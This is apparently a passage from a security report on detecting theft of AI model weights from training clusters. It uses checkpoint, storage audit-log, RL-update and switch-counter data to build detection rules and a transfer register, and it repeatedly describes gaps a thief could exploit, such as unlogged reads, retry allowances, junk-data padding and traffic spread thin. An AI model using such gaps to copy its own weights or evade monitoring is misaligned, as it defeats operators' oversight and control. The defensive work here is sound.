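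The interval between saves depended on the phase of training. Upstage lengthened the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 100,000.

| Text length | Checkpoints | Median interval | Estimated duration of a save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 466 | 133.5 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 36 | 199 minutes | 31.7 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens | 21 | 81.5 minutes | 30 seconds |

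In the first, main phase, the interval between saves had a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes, so most saves came within about ten minutes of the expected time. Lablup attributes the longer interval in the second phase to slower training steps, which suggests that the software saved after a fixed number of steps. If so, a defender could predict the next save more accurately by counting steps than by tracking elapsed time.

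In 87.9% of the 406 save bursts that Lablup examined in detail, at least 50 of the 60 servers were writing at once. Forty-eight servers wrote about 26 GB each, but the other twelve wrote about 2 GB each. A separate prediction for each server would therefore be more useful than an average of 20 GB, which fits none of them.

The volume per server stayed constant throughout, but the peak write rate fell from about 43 GB/s to 31 GB/s after mid-November, and Lablup could not establish why. As with collectives, bytes per event are a steadier baseline than bytes per second. Writing a second copy of the weights to another folder during a save would add 204 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, or 16% of the normal volume, which should be easy to see.

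Reads, by contrast, were concentrated at the start of a session, when the servers loaded the checkpoint and training data at up to about 230 GB/s. Over roughly 25 minutes, each server put about 200 GB into its page cache, the part of main memory where the operating system keeps recently read files. Reads from storage then fell to almost nothing because the servers could get the data they needed from the cache.

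Loading is much harder to predict than a save. Across 20 session starts, loading averaged 33 minutes at 150.8 GB/s, which would come to about 300 TB, but the page caches took in only about 12 TB. Repeated reads of the same files might explain the gap, but a defender who expected one checkpoint's worth of reads would be wrong by a large factor. A 204 GB copy of the weights is 1.7% of 12 TB and 0.07% of 300 TB.

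Starts were also frequent. Lablup counted 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days, about three a day. Only 13 of the 104 that operators started by hand reached training, and one automatic series of retries failed 30 times in a row. Fixing a fault can also change the pattern. Early in the deployment, starting a job took more than eight hours because thousands of small reads overwhelmed the storage system's file directory. Changes to the files and the storage software cut this to under eight minutes. The defender can't forecast the time of the next load, but can check that each load matches a session in the scheduler's records.

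### Why performance labels don't detect theft

To study performance, Lablup's analysts gave every interval one of three labels, testing for them in this order:

- **Save:** the cluster's total writes to storage exceed 20 GB/s.
- **Load:** GPU utilisation (the share of time that the GPUs are busy) is below 50%, and total reads exceed 2 GB/s.
- **Training:** everything else.

The labels are suited to measuring how long saves and restarts took, but they would make a poor security monitor because a thief could copy the model without producing an unusual label. At 2 GB/s, reading the 204 GB of weights takes 102 seconds and never exceeds the Load threshold. A faster read in the middle of a run would not count as a Load either, because the rule also requires GPU utilisation below 50% and the GPUs are then more than 99% busy. One server with a 200 Gb/s storage link could in principle read the weights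 in about eight seconds, and the interval would still count as Training.

A theft would also get an ordinary label during a checkpoint (Save) or a restart (Load). Save takes priority over the other labels.

The measurements behind the labels are more useful than the labels. Reads during training were close to zero, so a 204 GB read would stand out against that baseline. Lablup sampled its metrics every 30 seconds, and even an eight-second copy would raise the average for one sample to 6.8 GB/s. A security rule would therefore look for busy GPUs together with reads from the checkpoint store above some low threshold, a combination that the performance rules ignore. The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

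The numbers should also come from the storage system and its switches, which keep their own counts, rather than from the training servers, which supplied Lablup's numbers.

### Estimating writes on other clusters

Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, surveyed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs on VAST's systems. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and the models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters. The runs wrote asynchronous checkpoints to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB/s, and the rate had no clear relation to model size.

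The survey's main measure is overlap, the time spent writing a checkpoint to shared storage as a share of the interval between checkpoints. In one run with an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to write, an overlap of 9%. Almost every run had a median overlap below 10%. Lockwood turns this into a formula for the write speed that a job needs:

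**write bandwidth = checkpoint size ÷ (interval × overlap)**

The worked example is a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 GPUs. At 14 bytes per parameter, its checkpoint is 5.67 TB. With a 15-minute checkpoint interval and a 10% overlap, the write must finish within 90 seconds, which requires 63 GB/s of storage bandwidth.

Lockwood wrote the formula for storage buyers, but a defender can use it to predict when the storage network should be busy. In the example, checkpoint writes should take about 90 seconds of every 900. Bulk writes during the other 810 seconds would need another explanation, as would a save that ran at the usual speed for much longer than 90 seconds.

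The formula needs the checkpoint interval, which a defender can't work out from the hardware. Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, a later talk, covers 931 training jobs on 22 clusters. The median interval was 10 minutes, but the size of the GPU cluster explained only about 2% of the variation between jobs and the size of the model about 8%. The specific cluster a job ran on explained the most, at 16%, and nearly two-thirds of the variation was unexplained. Lockwood concludes that users seem to choose intervals arbitrarily. Overlap also varied widely, from 1.4% at the 5th percentile to 44.4% at the 95th. A generic profile of "normal" checkpointing would therefore raise false alarms on many legitimate jobs. The defender needs each job's own settings, which Lablup's data suggest the job will follow closely.

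All of this is a vendor's data about its own customers. Lockwood identified training jobs from storage records, without access to the GPU servers, and estimated each model's size by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, so the survey can't confirm that figure. Lablup's study isn't fully independent either, because its cluster used VAST storage and VAST helped to run it.

The method is still useful to a defender. Lockwood found training jobs by looking for regular peaks in write speed that coincided with growth in stored data. An operator can do this without trusting anything the training servers report.

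### Why reads deserve closer attention

A save puts the weights where the operator wants them. Anyone who steals a checkpoint from the store over the network has to read it first. An intruder may also write a copy to a less protected folder, but still has to read that copy to get it out.

Reads are also easier to judge because a typical training job makes so few of them. Lockwood's talk lined up 733 job restarts on a common timeline. Writes recurred with each checkpoint, while reads came in a single burst at the start, with no regular loading of training data afterwards. In an extreme case from *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026), a single drive under a checkpoint workload handled about 341 million writes, totalling 39.5 TiB, and 710 reads in just under eight hours.

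Theft remains hardest to detect at the start of a job. Lockwood found that 86% of jobs write harder than they read, but Lablup's cluster averaged 150.8 GB/s of reads during loading and 40.1 GB/s of writes during saves. In the design that Lockwood describes, a few servers read one copy of the checkpoint from storage and broadcast it to the rest. On Lablup's cluster, the store would then send about 1.3 TB, plus any training data, and an extra 204 GB would be much more visible than it is among 12 TB or 300 TB. The defender would have to allow for the broadcast when predicting traffic between servers at the start of a job, because it carries the weights.

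Some jobs read throughout training because their data doesn't fit in the servers' memory or local drives. Wilson and De Salvador list an image-generation workload that needs 77 MB/s for each GPU of a recent type. On 504 such GPUs, that would be 39 GB/s, or as much data as Lablup's 204 GB of weights about every five seconds. An operator can tell these reads from checkpoint reads by keeping checkpoints and training data on separate storage systems, or at least in folders whose reads are counted separately. Reads of the checkpoint data should then be rare except for restarts and authorised evaluation, deployment and replication.

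### What storage audit logs add

A byte counter can show that 204 GB left the store, but not which files were read or who requested them. Storage systems can record both in an audit log. According to VAST Data's *Audit Log Record Attributes*, each record can include the client's network address, the user, the file path, the operation, the time and the number of bytes transferred. The storage system produces these records, so an intruder who controls only a training server cannot change them directly.

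The user name on a request is weaker evidence than the address it came from. Under ordinary NFS authentication, the requesting server supplies the user's identity, so an intruder with administrator rights on that server can impersonate any user. Kerberos or client certificates make this harder. A request from a server that does not need to load a checkpoint is suspicious under any user name.

Read records are the most important part of the log, but operators often have to turn them on. VAST Data's *Enable Audit Logging to the Database* recommends starting with file creation, deletion and changes, and adding reads only deliberately, because they greatly increase the number of records on a busy system. The sample configuration in VAST Data's *6. Auditing* also leaves reads out. With those settings, a thief could read every checkpoint in the store without leaving a record in the log. The log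 also keeps records for only one hour by default, so evidence of a theft would be gone by the next morning.

The objection about log volume is weaker for checkpoints than for storage in general. Lablup's servers read an average of 440 KB per request while loading. At one log record per request, loading 12 TB would produce about 27 million records, but the hours of training that followed would add very few. VAST's software lets an administrator audit some parts of the file system more heavily than others, so an operator can log reads of the checkpoint folders and leave out the training data.

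Because each request is small, the defender also has to add up the logged bytes by client and folder over time. VAST offers a ready-made query for single records above a chosen number of bytes. At 440 KB per request, a 204 GB theft would appear as more than 460,000 records, and a threshold of, say, 1 GB would catch none of them.

Other vendors' logs work differently. Dell's *Isilon OneFS* documentation describes a record, made when a program closes a file, that gives the total bytes read since the program opened it. This makes it easier to add up reads, but the total isn't available until the file is closed. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* describes a setting that logs only one read when the same client and user read a file several times within a set interval. With this setting, a thief who copied a checkpoint from a server that had just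 loaded it for a restart might add nothing to the log. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* describes a log that also captures access by administrators working directly on the storage system's own machines, who can read files without going through NFS.

An administrator of the storage system may be able to switch auditing off or delete its records, so copies should go promptly to a separate security system. VAST's software can export them in a standard format. The defender can then compare each read of a checkpoint folder with the scheduler's list of sessions. The client should belong to a session that is starting, and its reads should stop once training begins. The defender can also compare the total reads in the log with the outgoing data on the switch ports next to the storage system. If the ports carry far more than the log accounts for, either the log has a gap or someone is reading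 the store by a route that it doesn't cover.

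## Accounting for other authorised copies of the model

Collectives and checkpoints make up most of the traffic in a job that trains a model from scratch. Developers also send ready-to-run copies of the model to machines that generate training data, test the model or serve customers. These transfers look the most like theft because they leave out the optimizer state and often use a smaller number format, as a thief's copy would. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 2.05 TB at 2 bytes per parameter and about 1 TB at 1 byte.

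### Weight updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the trainers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at ByteDance. Rollout servers run the current model on a batch of prompts, a scoring step grades the responses, and the trainers use the grades to compute new weights. The rollout servers then need a copy of the new weights. Generating responses can take more than 90% of the training time, so many developers do this on separate GPUs. Updates typically come every few minutes to tens of minutes, and at large scale each one sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs.

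Some jobs update far less often. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one step of RL on Kimi K2 takes 2.8 to 3.9 hours, including about 7 minutes for the update. Such a job would send out new weights only six to nine times a day.

GPUs often sit idle during an update, so engineers try to make it short. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, saw GPUs in one production job spend up to 27% of the run waiting for weights. They give a lower bound on the time an update takes:

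**shortest time = the larger of M ÷ B_T and M_v ÷ B_v**

M is the size of the model, and B_T is the trainers' combined outgoing bandwidth. M_v is the size of the part of the model that rollout server v needs, and B_v is that server's incoming bandwidth. The slowest rollout server sets the second value. In the largest test, 32 trainer servers sent the 2.05 TB Kimi K2 to eight rollout engines of four servers each, and every server had 400 GB/s of bandwidth. The trainers could send one copy in 0.16 seconds, but each rollout server needed about a quarter of the model, which takes at least 1.3 seconds to receive. The actual update took about twice that long.

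Update times vary widely between systems, even for models of about the same size. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares a broadcast with direct RDMA transfers for the same model. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes weights directly from training GPUs into the memory of inference GPUs, which run the model to produce answers. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a smaller job in which gathering, converting and loading weights takes up most of the update time. *Checkpoint Engine* is Moonshot's own update tool.

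| Measured by | What an update delivers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | A trillion-parameter model, from 256 GPUs to 128 | 1.3 s |
| *WeightBridge* | Eight copies of 2.05 TB | just under 3 s |
| Ye and colleagues | Copies of about 1.06 TB to 256 GPUs, with mocked weights | 3.1 s |
| LMSYS, direct RDMA | A model of about 1 TB | 7.2 s |
| *FlashNext-RL* | About 260 GB to six engines | 15–18 s |
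| *Checkpoint Engine* | A trillion-parameter model to thousands of GPUs | about 20 s |
| LMSYS, broadcast | A model of about 1 TB | 53 s |

The defender should measure the size of an update as well as its duration. In *FlashNext-RL*, the model includes a 95 GiB lookup table that is never sent with the updates, because every engine keeps its own copy. If that table crossed the network in the middle of a run, the weight updates would not explain the transfer.

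### A worked case: 64 copies every five minutes

Suppose a developer trains a 1 TB model with 64 rollout replicas (complete running copies) and updates them every five minutes. At 288 updates a day, the replicas receive 1 TB × 64 × 288 = 18,432 TB daily, or about 18 petabytes (PB). The first update would break a rule that weights never leave the trainers. At 32 GPUs per replica, this setup needs 2,048 rollout GPUs, which is not extreme, since Moonshot already uses *Checkpoint Engine* to update Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs.

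Much less data may leave the trainers if the rollout servers get weights from one another. In *WeightBridge*, the trainers together send exactly one copy, and the rollout servers pass the pieces on to one another. *TensorHub* lets a server fetch the weights from any other server that has them, even one still receiving its own copy.

Many systems now send only the values that changed. RL adjusts the weights only slightly, and most of these adjustments disappear when the software rounds each weight to 2 bytes. *NeMo-DCR* reports that only 1–2% of the stored values change per step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses this to make updates 32 to 54 times smaller, or up to about 100 times smaller after compression, without altering the result. Fireworks' *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*, a vendor's description of its own product, gives an example in which the system sends a full snapshot every 25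 steps and, in between, sends changes that are 3–5% of the full size.

The table applies these methods to the worked case, using 4% for the partial updates.

| Delivery method | Leaves the trainers per day | Reaches the replicas per day | A stolen 1 TB copy as a share of what leaves the trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers send every replica a full copy | 18,432 TB | 18,432 TB | 0.005% |
| Trainers send one full copy and replicas pass it on | 288 TB | 18,432 TB | 0.35% |
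| As above, but with a full copy only every 25 updates | 22.6 TB | 1,445 TB | 4.4% |

Broadcasts can push the total above 18 PB. In the broadcast that LMSYS describes, every GPU in a replica receives the full weights and keeps only its own slice. As with all-reduce, the defender therefore has to know which method the job uses.

Counting copies works better than adding up bytes. Each full update should send 1 TB to each of 64 known replicas, so a 65th destination stands out under every method. Timing also helps, because if an update takes 7 seconds, whole-model transfers should fill only about 2% of each five-minute interval. The window for expected transfers has to be wider when replicas fetch new weights at different times, as in *TensorHub*, where some finish their responses later than others.

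Partial updates also make theft of a full copy easier to detect, except when a full snapshot is due. A thief who takes a full snapshot can probably ignore later updates, since a model a few steps old is nearly as useful as the latest version. Full snapshots therefore need the closest checking.

### Copies for testing, research and release

Developers test new checkpoints before customers use them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this cycle at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, computes new weights, evaluates them and releases them if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. Each version must be copied once for evaluation and, if it passes, once to each server group in the production fleet. For a 1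 TB model with 500 replicas, a release every five hours would add 2.4 PB of traffic a day.

A copy's destination may not show what the copy is for. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference system that handles evaluations, internal use, customer traffic and RL rollouts, and can start a new deployment in seconds. On such a system, the same server can hold an evaluation copy and, later that day, a customer-facing one.

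Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, so they need its weights and not just its answers. They usually copy the weights from the checkpoint store to a few servers where they run their own programs. The systems papers that time RL updates don't cover this traffic, but each transfer is one full copy of the model, and a 2 TB copy takes 80 seconds over a 200 Gb/s storage link. How often these transfers happen depends on when people request them, so a defender can't derive their frequency from a training configuration.

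Inference fleets also load weights between releases. *FlashBoot* (2026) lists the occasions: starting a new service, restoring a model that the system unloaded to free capacity, adding replicas when demand rises, and replacing failed servers. Only the start of a new service is likely to be scheduled in advance. In *DeepServe* (2025), an automatic scaler adds servers based on load or missed response-time targets. Weights can also come from another inference server, as in *λScale* (2025), which sends models from one server to others over RDMA. Loading can take less than a second within a rack of closely connected servers, or several minutes through disk.

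### Copies to another site

Long-distance links are slower, so full copies take much longer. *NeMo-DCR* reports 87.5 minutes to send a 2,215 GB checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions through object storage (a network service that holds files). Sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds, even in tests that changed 3–5% of the values.

The number of bytes depends on where the defender counts them. In the full-copy test, eight training servers each uploaded an eighth of the checkpoint, and eight rollout servers each downloaded all of it. The store therefore received 2.2 TB and sent 17.7 TB. It also kept a complete copy, which an attacker could steal until someone deletes it.

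*TensorHub* avoids repeated long-distance transfers by sending one copy to the far site, where the other replicas fetch it locally. Ye and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model and four remote replicas of about 20 GB each. The older method sent all four copies across the link, or 80 GB per update, while the new one sent 20 GB. If the defender still expected 80 GB, three stolen copies could cross the link without pushing traffic above the expected total.

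Sites may also exchange full checkpoints as backups, typically on a schedule or before maintenance. The draft SL5 standard, which is meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, has its own rule on moving weights between sites.

### A register of authorised transfers

The remedy is a register that lists each permitted movement of weights before it happens. Nobody can approve 18,432 deliveries a day by hand, so a person has to approve a rule for each RL job, and software creates an entry for each update. Copies to other sites are rare enough for people to approve individually. The table gives an example of each type of entry.

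| Field | RL updates in the worked case | One copy to another site |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by | Training lead and security officer, when the job starts | Two named people, for this copy |
| Model version | The version that the trainers have just published | One named checkpoint |
| Source | The job's trainers, and replicas that already hold this version | Checkpoint store |
| Destination | The 64 replicas in the scheduler's current list | A named gateway at the second site |
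| Expected bytes | 1 TB per replica per update | 2.2 TB, once |
| Time window | 60 seconds after publication | Two hours on a named date |

Software then compares the entries with the traffic:

1. It adds up the observed bytes by source, destination and time.
2. It looks for an entry that covers each large transfer and checks all the fields that the network data can confirm.
3. It deducts the bytes from that entry's allowance, so that nobody can use one approval twice.
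4. It adds anything left over to the residual.
5. It closes the entry when the transfer finishes or the window ends, and reports approved transfers that never took place.

The observed traffic should be measured on the network, because the servers' own logs can miss RDMA transfers such as the one-sided writes that Licker and colleagues use.

Organisations already routinely require approval for changes and keep lists of permitted connections, and NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes controls for both. RL software also keeps useful records. Fireworks gives each snapshot an identifier, a link to the previous snapshot and checksums, and its replicas report when they are ready. *TensorHub* has a central server that tracks which workers hold which version of the weights. Engineers built these records to make updates fast and correct, and the records don't show that anyone approved a copy. The proposal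 is to combine them with named approvals and byte allowances, then check the result against the fabric's traffic, but its false-alarm rate on a working cluster is unknown.

### Where the register fails

Register entries go out of date quickly. ByteDance runs some rollout servers on spare machines that other work can reclaim without notice. If another team takes over a machine and its network address stays in the register, the new user can receive weights without raising an alarm. Each entry should therefore refer to a job, take the job's current addresses from the scheduler, and expire when the job ends. If an entry is missing because the scheduler's list arrived late, a legitimate replica will raise a false alarm.

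Failures cause unplanned copies of the weights. A restarted rollout server needs the latest weights before it can work, and *Checkpoint Engine* has a separate transfer path for servers that join or restart during a run. The register needs to allow for these transfers and for checkpoint reads at restart. It can cover routine repairs with a rule that permits one new copy for each failure in the scheduler's records.

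When an update fails partway in *NeMo-DCR*, the retry sends 1.62 to 1.67 times as many bytes as the first attempt. If the defender always allowed for a retry's bytes, a thief could use that allowance to hide stolen data whenever an update succeeded, so the defender should add the allowance only after a recorded failure.

An emergency, such as a failing storage system, may require moving checkpoints to another site in the middle of the night. If approval takes too long, staff will bypass the register or ask for broad permanent exceptions. An emergency entry should need two people, name a specific destination and expire within hours, and someone else should review it the next day. Frequent emergency entries suggest that the normal rules don't fit the work.

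An insider who can write to the register can authorise a theft in advance. Two-person approval makes this harder, provided the person who requests a transfer can't also approve it. The security team should run the register on separate systems and keep a history that administrators of the training cluster can't edit. Software should also reject transfers to any machine not listed in the inventory of machines inside the boundary, whoever approves them. Copies that must leave the boundary then need a separate, slower procedure.

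If the scheduler or automatic scaler can create register entries, an intruder who controls it can authorise a machine without editing the register directly. The defender can limit the damage by letting this software choose only from a fixed pool of servers and by setting a maximum number of replicas. Two insiders working together, or an intruder who controls both the pool and the scheduler, could still get past these checks.

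An authorised copy can also become the source of a theft. In the worked case, 64 replicas hold the full model, and the register records how each one received it. Some designs also keep the weights outside the GPUs. *Laminar* (2025) stores a copy in the main memory of the rollout machines, where an intruder with administrator rights could read it without involving the GPUs. Each onward transfer therefore needs its own entry in the register, and permission to receive the model should not include permission to send it to any machine outside the job.

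## Reading switch port counters and fabric-manager telemetry

To use a prediction of legitimate traffic, the defender also has to measure the actual traffic. The easiest way is to read the switches' port counters, which already keep running totals of the bytes and packets passing through each port. An intruder who controls only a server can't alter these totals. But the totals omit most of what an investigator would want to know, so their usefulness depends heavily on which ports the defender compares.

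### What a port counter records

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters* lists four basic traffic counters: data sent, data received, packets sent and packets received. They cover all the virtual lanes (separate queues that share one cable) and include packets with errors but not the link packets that keep the connection running. The count of data sent includes packet headers, so the prediction has to include them too.

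None of these counters records a packet's destination, the program that sent it or its contents. A port that sends 1 TB of gradients shows the same total as one that sends 1 TB of stolen weights. Dividing bytes by packets gives the average packet size, which can distinguish bulk data from short control messages but not one kind of bulk data from another.

Some error counters are useful for security. InfiniBand divides a fabric into partitions, which are groups of machines allowed to exchange packets, and each packet carries a key identifying its partition. When a switch that enforces partitions blocks a packet with the wrong key, it adds one to a "constraint error" counter. This counter should stay at zero on a well-configured training cluster, so even a few blocked packets justify checking the server that sent them. The counter doesn't register theft between machines in the same partition.

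Ethernet switches keep similar totals. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* describes how to collect byte and packet counts in each direction on switches that run Cumulus Linux, the company's Ethernet switch software. On a RoCE network, these totals combine RDMA with any other traffic that uses the port.

### Units and counter size

The InfiniBand specification defines data counters in units of four bytes, and perfquery, a standard diagnostic tool, displays the counts without converting them to bytes. Rosenstock (2007), in *Perfquery XmtWords, not XmtBytes*, explained the unit to a user confused by the tool's output. NVIDIA's counter list labels the counters "in bytes" but describes them as bytes divided by four. A monitor that treats the counts as bytes will record a 2 TB theft as 0.5 TB. The operator can check the unit by sending a known amount of data between two idle servers and reading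 the counter before and after.

The older data counters are also far too small. A 32-bit counter has 2³² possible values, so at four bytes per unit and 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) it fills up almost at once:

**2³² × 4 bytes = 17.2 GB, and 17.2 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.34 seconds**

Sources differ on what happens when a counter reaches its maximum. Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes counters that stay there. A monitor that subtracts one reading from the next would then report no traffic, however much the port carried. Lameter (2015), in *IB 64 bit counter support*, describes byte counters that returned to zero several times a minute. In that case, the readings don't show how many multiples of 17.2 GB the monitor missed.

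Lameter's proposed changes to Linux replaced these counters with 64-bit ones. A 64-bit counter in four-byte units would take about 47 years to fill at 400 Gb/s. If its value falls, the device probably restarted or someone reset the counter, and the defender should find out which.

### How UFM collects the counters

Many InfiniBand clusters use NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) to configure the fabric and gather its telemetry. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, a manager sends a query packet to each device on the fabric, and an agent in the device replies with the counters.

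NVIDIA's *Telemetry* describes two collections that UFM makes. The table combines that description with the separate lists of fields, including NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields*.

| | Primary telemetry | Secondary telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Default interval | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Number of counters | About 30 | About 120 |
| Traffic | 64-bit totals of bytes and packets in each direction, and packets discarded | The same, with separate counts for packets to one destination and to several (multicast) |
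| Location | Device and port | The same, plus the device and port at the other end of the cable |
| Time | One timestamp | Also the time at which each port's counters arrived |

UFM uses the primary data for its dashboard and for alerts when a port passes a set threshold, but by default it saves this data to its history only every five minutes. An investigator who looks at the history the next day will see five-minute intervals. Based on NVIDIA's figures, keeping the 30-second readings for 30 days takes only about 70 GB for a fabric of 1,000 nodes with eight ports each.

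Operators can change both intervals, but NVIDIA warns that this may affect performance and advises consulting its support staff before doing so on a production system. It is safer to leave UFM's intervals alone and copy each reading to a separate security system as it arrives.

### What a sampling interval hides

At full speed, a 400 Gb/s port can carry 15 TB in 300 seconds and 1.5 TB in 30 seconds, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter can pass between two primary readings. The counter keeps a running total, so it still includes those bytes, but the defender can't see when they moved between readings. For example, a port that carries 1.5 TB in 300 seconds may have run at 40 Gb/s throughout or at 400 Gb/s for 30 seconds.

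The effect on detection depends on how much the port normally carries. In the 405-billion-parameter case with a ring all-reduce, each GPU's port sends about 12.6 GB in a step of just over six seconds. The table shows the theft of the GPU's own part of the weights (6.3 GB) and the theft of a whole copy (810 GB), each through one such port.

| Interval | Normal traffic | With 6.3 GB stolen | With 810 GB stolen |
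|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 GB | 10% above normal | 14 times normal |
| 300 seconds | 605 GB | 1% above normal | 2.3 times normal |

Shorter intervals make the theft a larger share of each reading, but they make normal traffic vary more between readings. A 30-second interval covers 4.8 steps, so some readings include four gradient exchanges and others five. That difference is 12.6 GB, twice the size of the smaller theft.

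The defender can reduce this error by comparing running totals since the start of the job, because the mismatch at the edges never exceeds about one step's traffic, while stolen bytes accumulate. Comparing GPUs that hold the same part of the model also helps, but UFM may read their ports at slightly different moments, so the arrival times in the secondary telemetry matter.

Newer equipment can sample the counters much more often. NVIDIA says Cumulus Linux can read them every 100 to 12,750 microseconds on its Spectrum-4 and later switches. To compare switches at this speed, the operator must synchronise their clocks to within microseconds. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, used such readings to debug large training clusters. During a collective held up by one slow server, the healthy ports were either sending at full speed or idle. A steady stream of stolen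 data might show up as traffic during the idle periods, but the paper reports only performance faults, such as a background process that interrupted a benchmark.

Fast sampling produces too much data for constant use to be practical. Reading one counter on one port every 100 microseconds produces about 90 MB in 10 seconds. For 16,384 ports, that would be 147 GB/s, about three times what a 400 Gb/s port can carry. The streaming mode also stops after an hour at most, and the operator has to restart it. Fast sampling is therefore better for investigating a few ports already identified from the slower readings.

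### Checks that use only totals

Comparing each port with the job's predicted volume is the basic check, but several others don't need a formula for the job's traffic.

The counters at the two ends of a cable should match. If a server's card sends 600 GB, the switch port it connects to should receive 600 GB, apart from small differences because the counters are read at slightly different times. To compare them, the defender needs to know which ports are connected, and UFM reports this only in its secondary telemetry. The comparison detects faulty or falsified counters, but it can't detect theft directly, because stolen data raises the totals at both ends.

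The same reasoning applies to a whole switch. The bytes that enter it should equal the bytes that leave, apart from discarded packets and traffic that begins or ends in the switch itself. Multicast is an exception, because the switch receives one packet and sends out several copies. If more bytes enter than leave and the discard counters don't explain the difference, the defender may have left a port out of the calculation.

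The balance between sent and received bytes is a more powerful check when the defender adds up all the servers in a job. If the job's servers send data only to one another over the compute fabric, everything they send should arrive at another of them:

**bytes sent by the job's servers − bytes received by the job's servers = bytes that left the job**

The result should be close to zero. On a large cluster, reading the ports at different moments could create false differences of many terabytes, so the defender should take the totals while the job is stopped. Interruptions stopped Meta's run about every 2.7 hours. In that time, the worked configuration would send about 321,000 TB, and one stolen copy of 0.81 TB would be 2.5 parts per million of that traffic. Integer counters on a network that rarely loses packets might be accurate enough to show a difference that small, but no prediction of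 the job's traffic could be.

That calculation shows only that the counters are precise enough. Multicast and retransmitted packets can exceed a few parts per million, so the defender would have to measure and subtract them. The defender would also need separate totals for the job's ordinary connections to outside machines. An attacker could still cancel the difference by having the outside machine send back an equal amount of junk data, but this would double the traffic at that machine's port.

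Idle ports are the easiest to check. Unused switch ports and ports connected to spare servers or servers between jobs should carry little beyond management messages, so a few gigabytes on one of them needs an explanation. The scheduler's current list shows which servers are idle.

### The same terabyte inside the fabric and at an exit

A 1 TB transfer can be invisible or obvious depending on where the defender counts traffic. The table uses five-minute totals. The first two rows come from the 405-billion-parameter configuration. The third assumes an exit that averages 1 Gb/s, and the last assumes one that carries only the measurements from Lablup's cluster, which total 2.3 GB a day.

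| Where the defender counts | Normal traffic in five minutes | An extra 1 TB compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| All 16,384 GPU ports together | 9,900 TB | 0.01% |
| One GPU's port | 605 GB | 1.7 times |
| Exit that averages 1 Gb/s | 37.5 GB | 27 times |
| Exit that carries only measurements | 8 MB | about 125,000 times |

These comparisons assume that the whole terabyte passes within one interval. If the theft were spread over a day, it would add 9% to the 10.8 TB that the 1 Gb/s exit normally carries in that time. It would still stand out on the exit that carries only measurements, unless the operator also routed a busy service through that exit.

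An exit may also have more than one port. If an operator joins four cables into one logical link, or adds a backup connection that is normally idle, the defender needs the total across all the ports. The inventory of boundary links should list every physical port, including management ports, and software should report any exit port with missing readings.

### How multipath routing weakens attribution

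Large fabrics have many routes between any two servers. On a conventional Ethernet fabric, a switch usually chooses a route by a fixed calculation on the packet's addresses, so all packets in one connection follow the same path. A large theft then adds its full volume to the links on one path, which a defender can follow from switch to switch.

The method is simple but can put several large flows on the same link. In a test by Khashab and colleagues, the median pair of GPUs reached 300 Gb/s over 400 Gb/s connections, but some pairs reached only 25 Gb/s. Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet design for training clusters, avoids this by packet spraying, in which each switch sends each packet through one of its least busy ports. A single transfer therefore spreads over all the available links. Recent versions also divide the network into four separate planes. An 800 Gb/s network card has four 200 Gb/s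 connections, one to each plane, and chooses a plane for each packet.

Suppose each plane's first switch has 32 ports to servers and 32 uplinks to the next layer, and gradient traffic is the same as in the 405-billion-parameter case. If a server sends an extra 1 TB through one card within five minutes, each of the card's four connections carries an extra 250 GB, which is 1.7 times its normal traffic. The switches divide each 250 GB among 32 uplinks, so each uplink carries only 7.8 GB more, about 5% above normal. An operator can't tell from an uplink's total which server sent the extra data.

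Even with packet spraying, all of a server's packets pass through its own ports, so the sender can still be identified there. The defender should therefore count traffic at the ports where servers join the fabric and add up each network card's traffic across all planes. In a four-plane fabric, leaving out one plane's readings misses a quarter of the traffic.

The defender can also check whether traffic is spread evenly. Khashab and colleagues group links that should carry equal traffic, such as one switch's uplinks, and treat any unevenness as a sign of a fault. In their examples, a wrongly configured card or library caused an obvious imbalance. Stolen data sent by ordinary RDMA would spread as evenly as everything else, so this check would miss it. It might catch an intruder's tool that requires packets to arrive in order, because the switches can't spray those packets across links. Failed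 links also cause imbalance, and the paper treats them as normal at this scale.

### What UFM Cyber-AI looks for

NVIDIA sells an analytics product, UFM Cyber-AI, that applies statistics and machine learning to InfiniBand telemetry. According to its documentation, the product is meant to find degraded performance, failing components and "abnormal usage patterns". Abnormal usage could include theft. NVIDIA's *Cyber-AI Analytics*, from the version 2.10.0 manual of November 2024, describes the product's alerts.

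| Alert | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Link anomaly | A link's measurements depart from a baseline that the system keeps updating |
| Link failure prediction | A pattern that has preceded failures in the past, 1 to 24 hours ahead |
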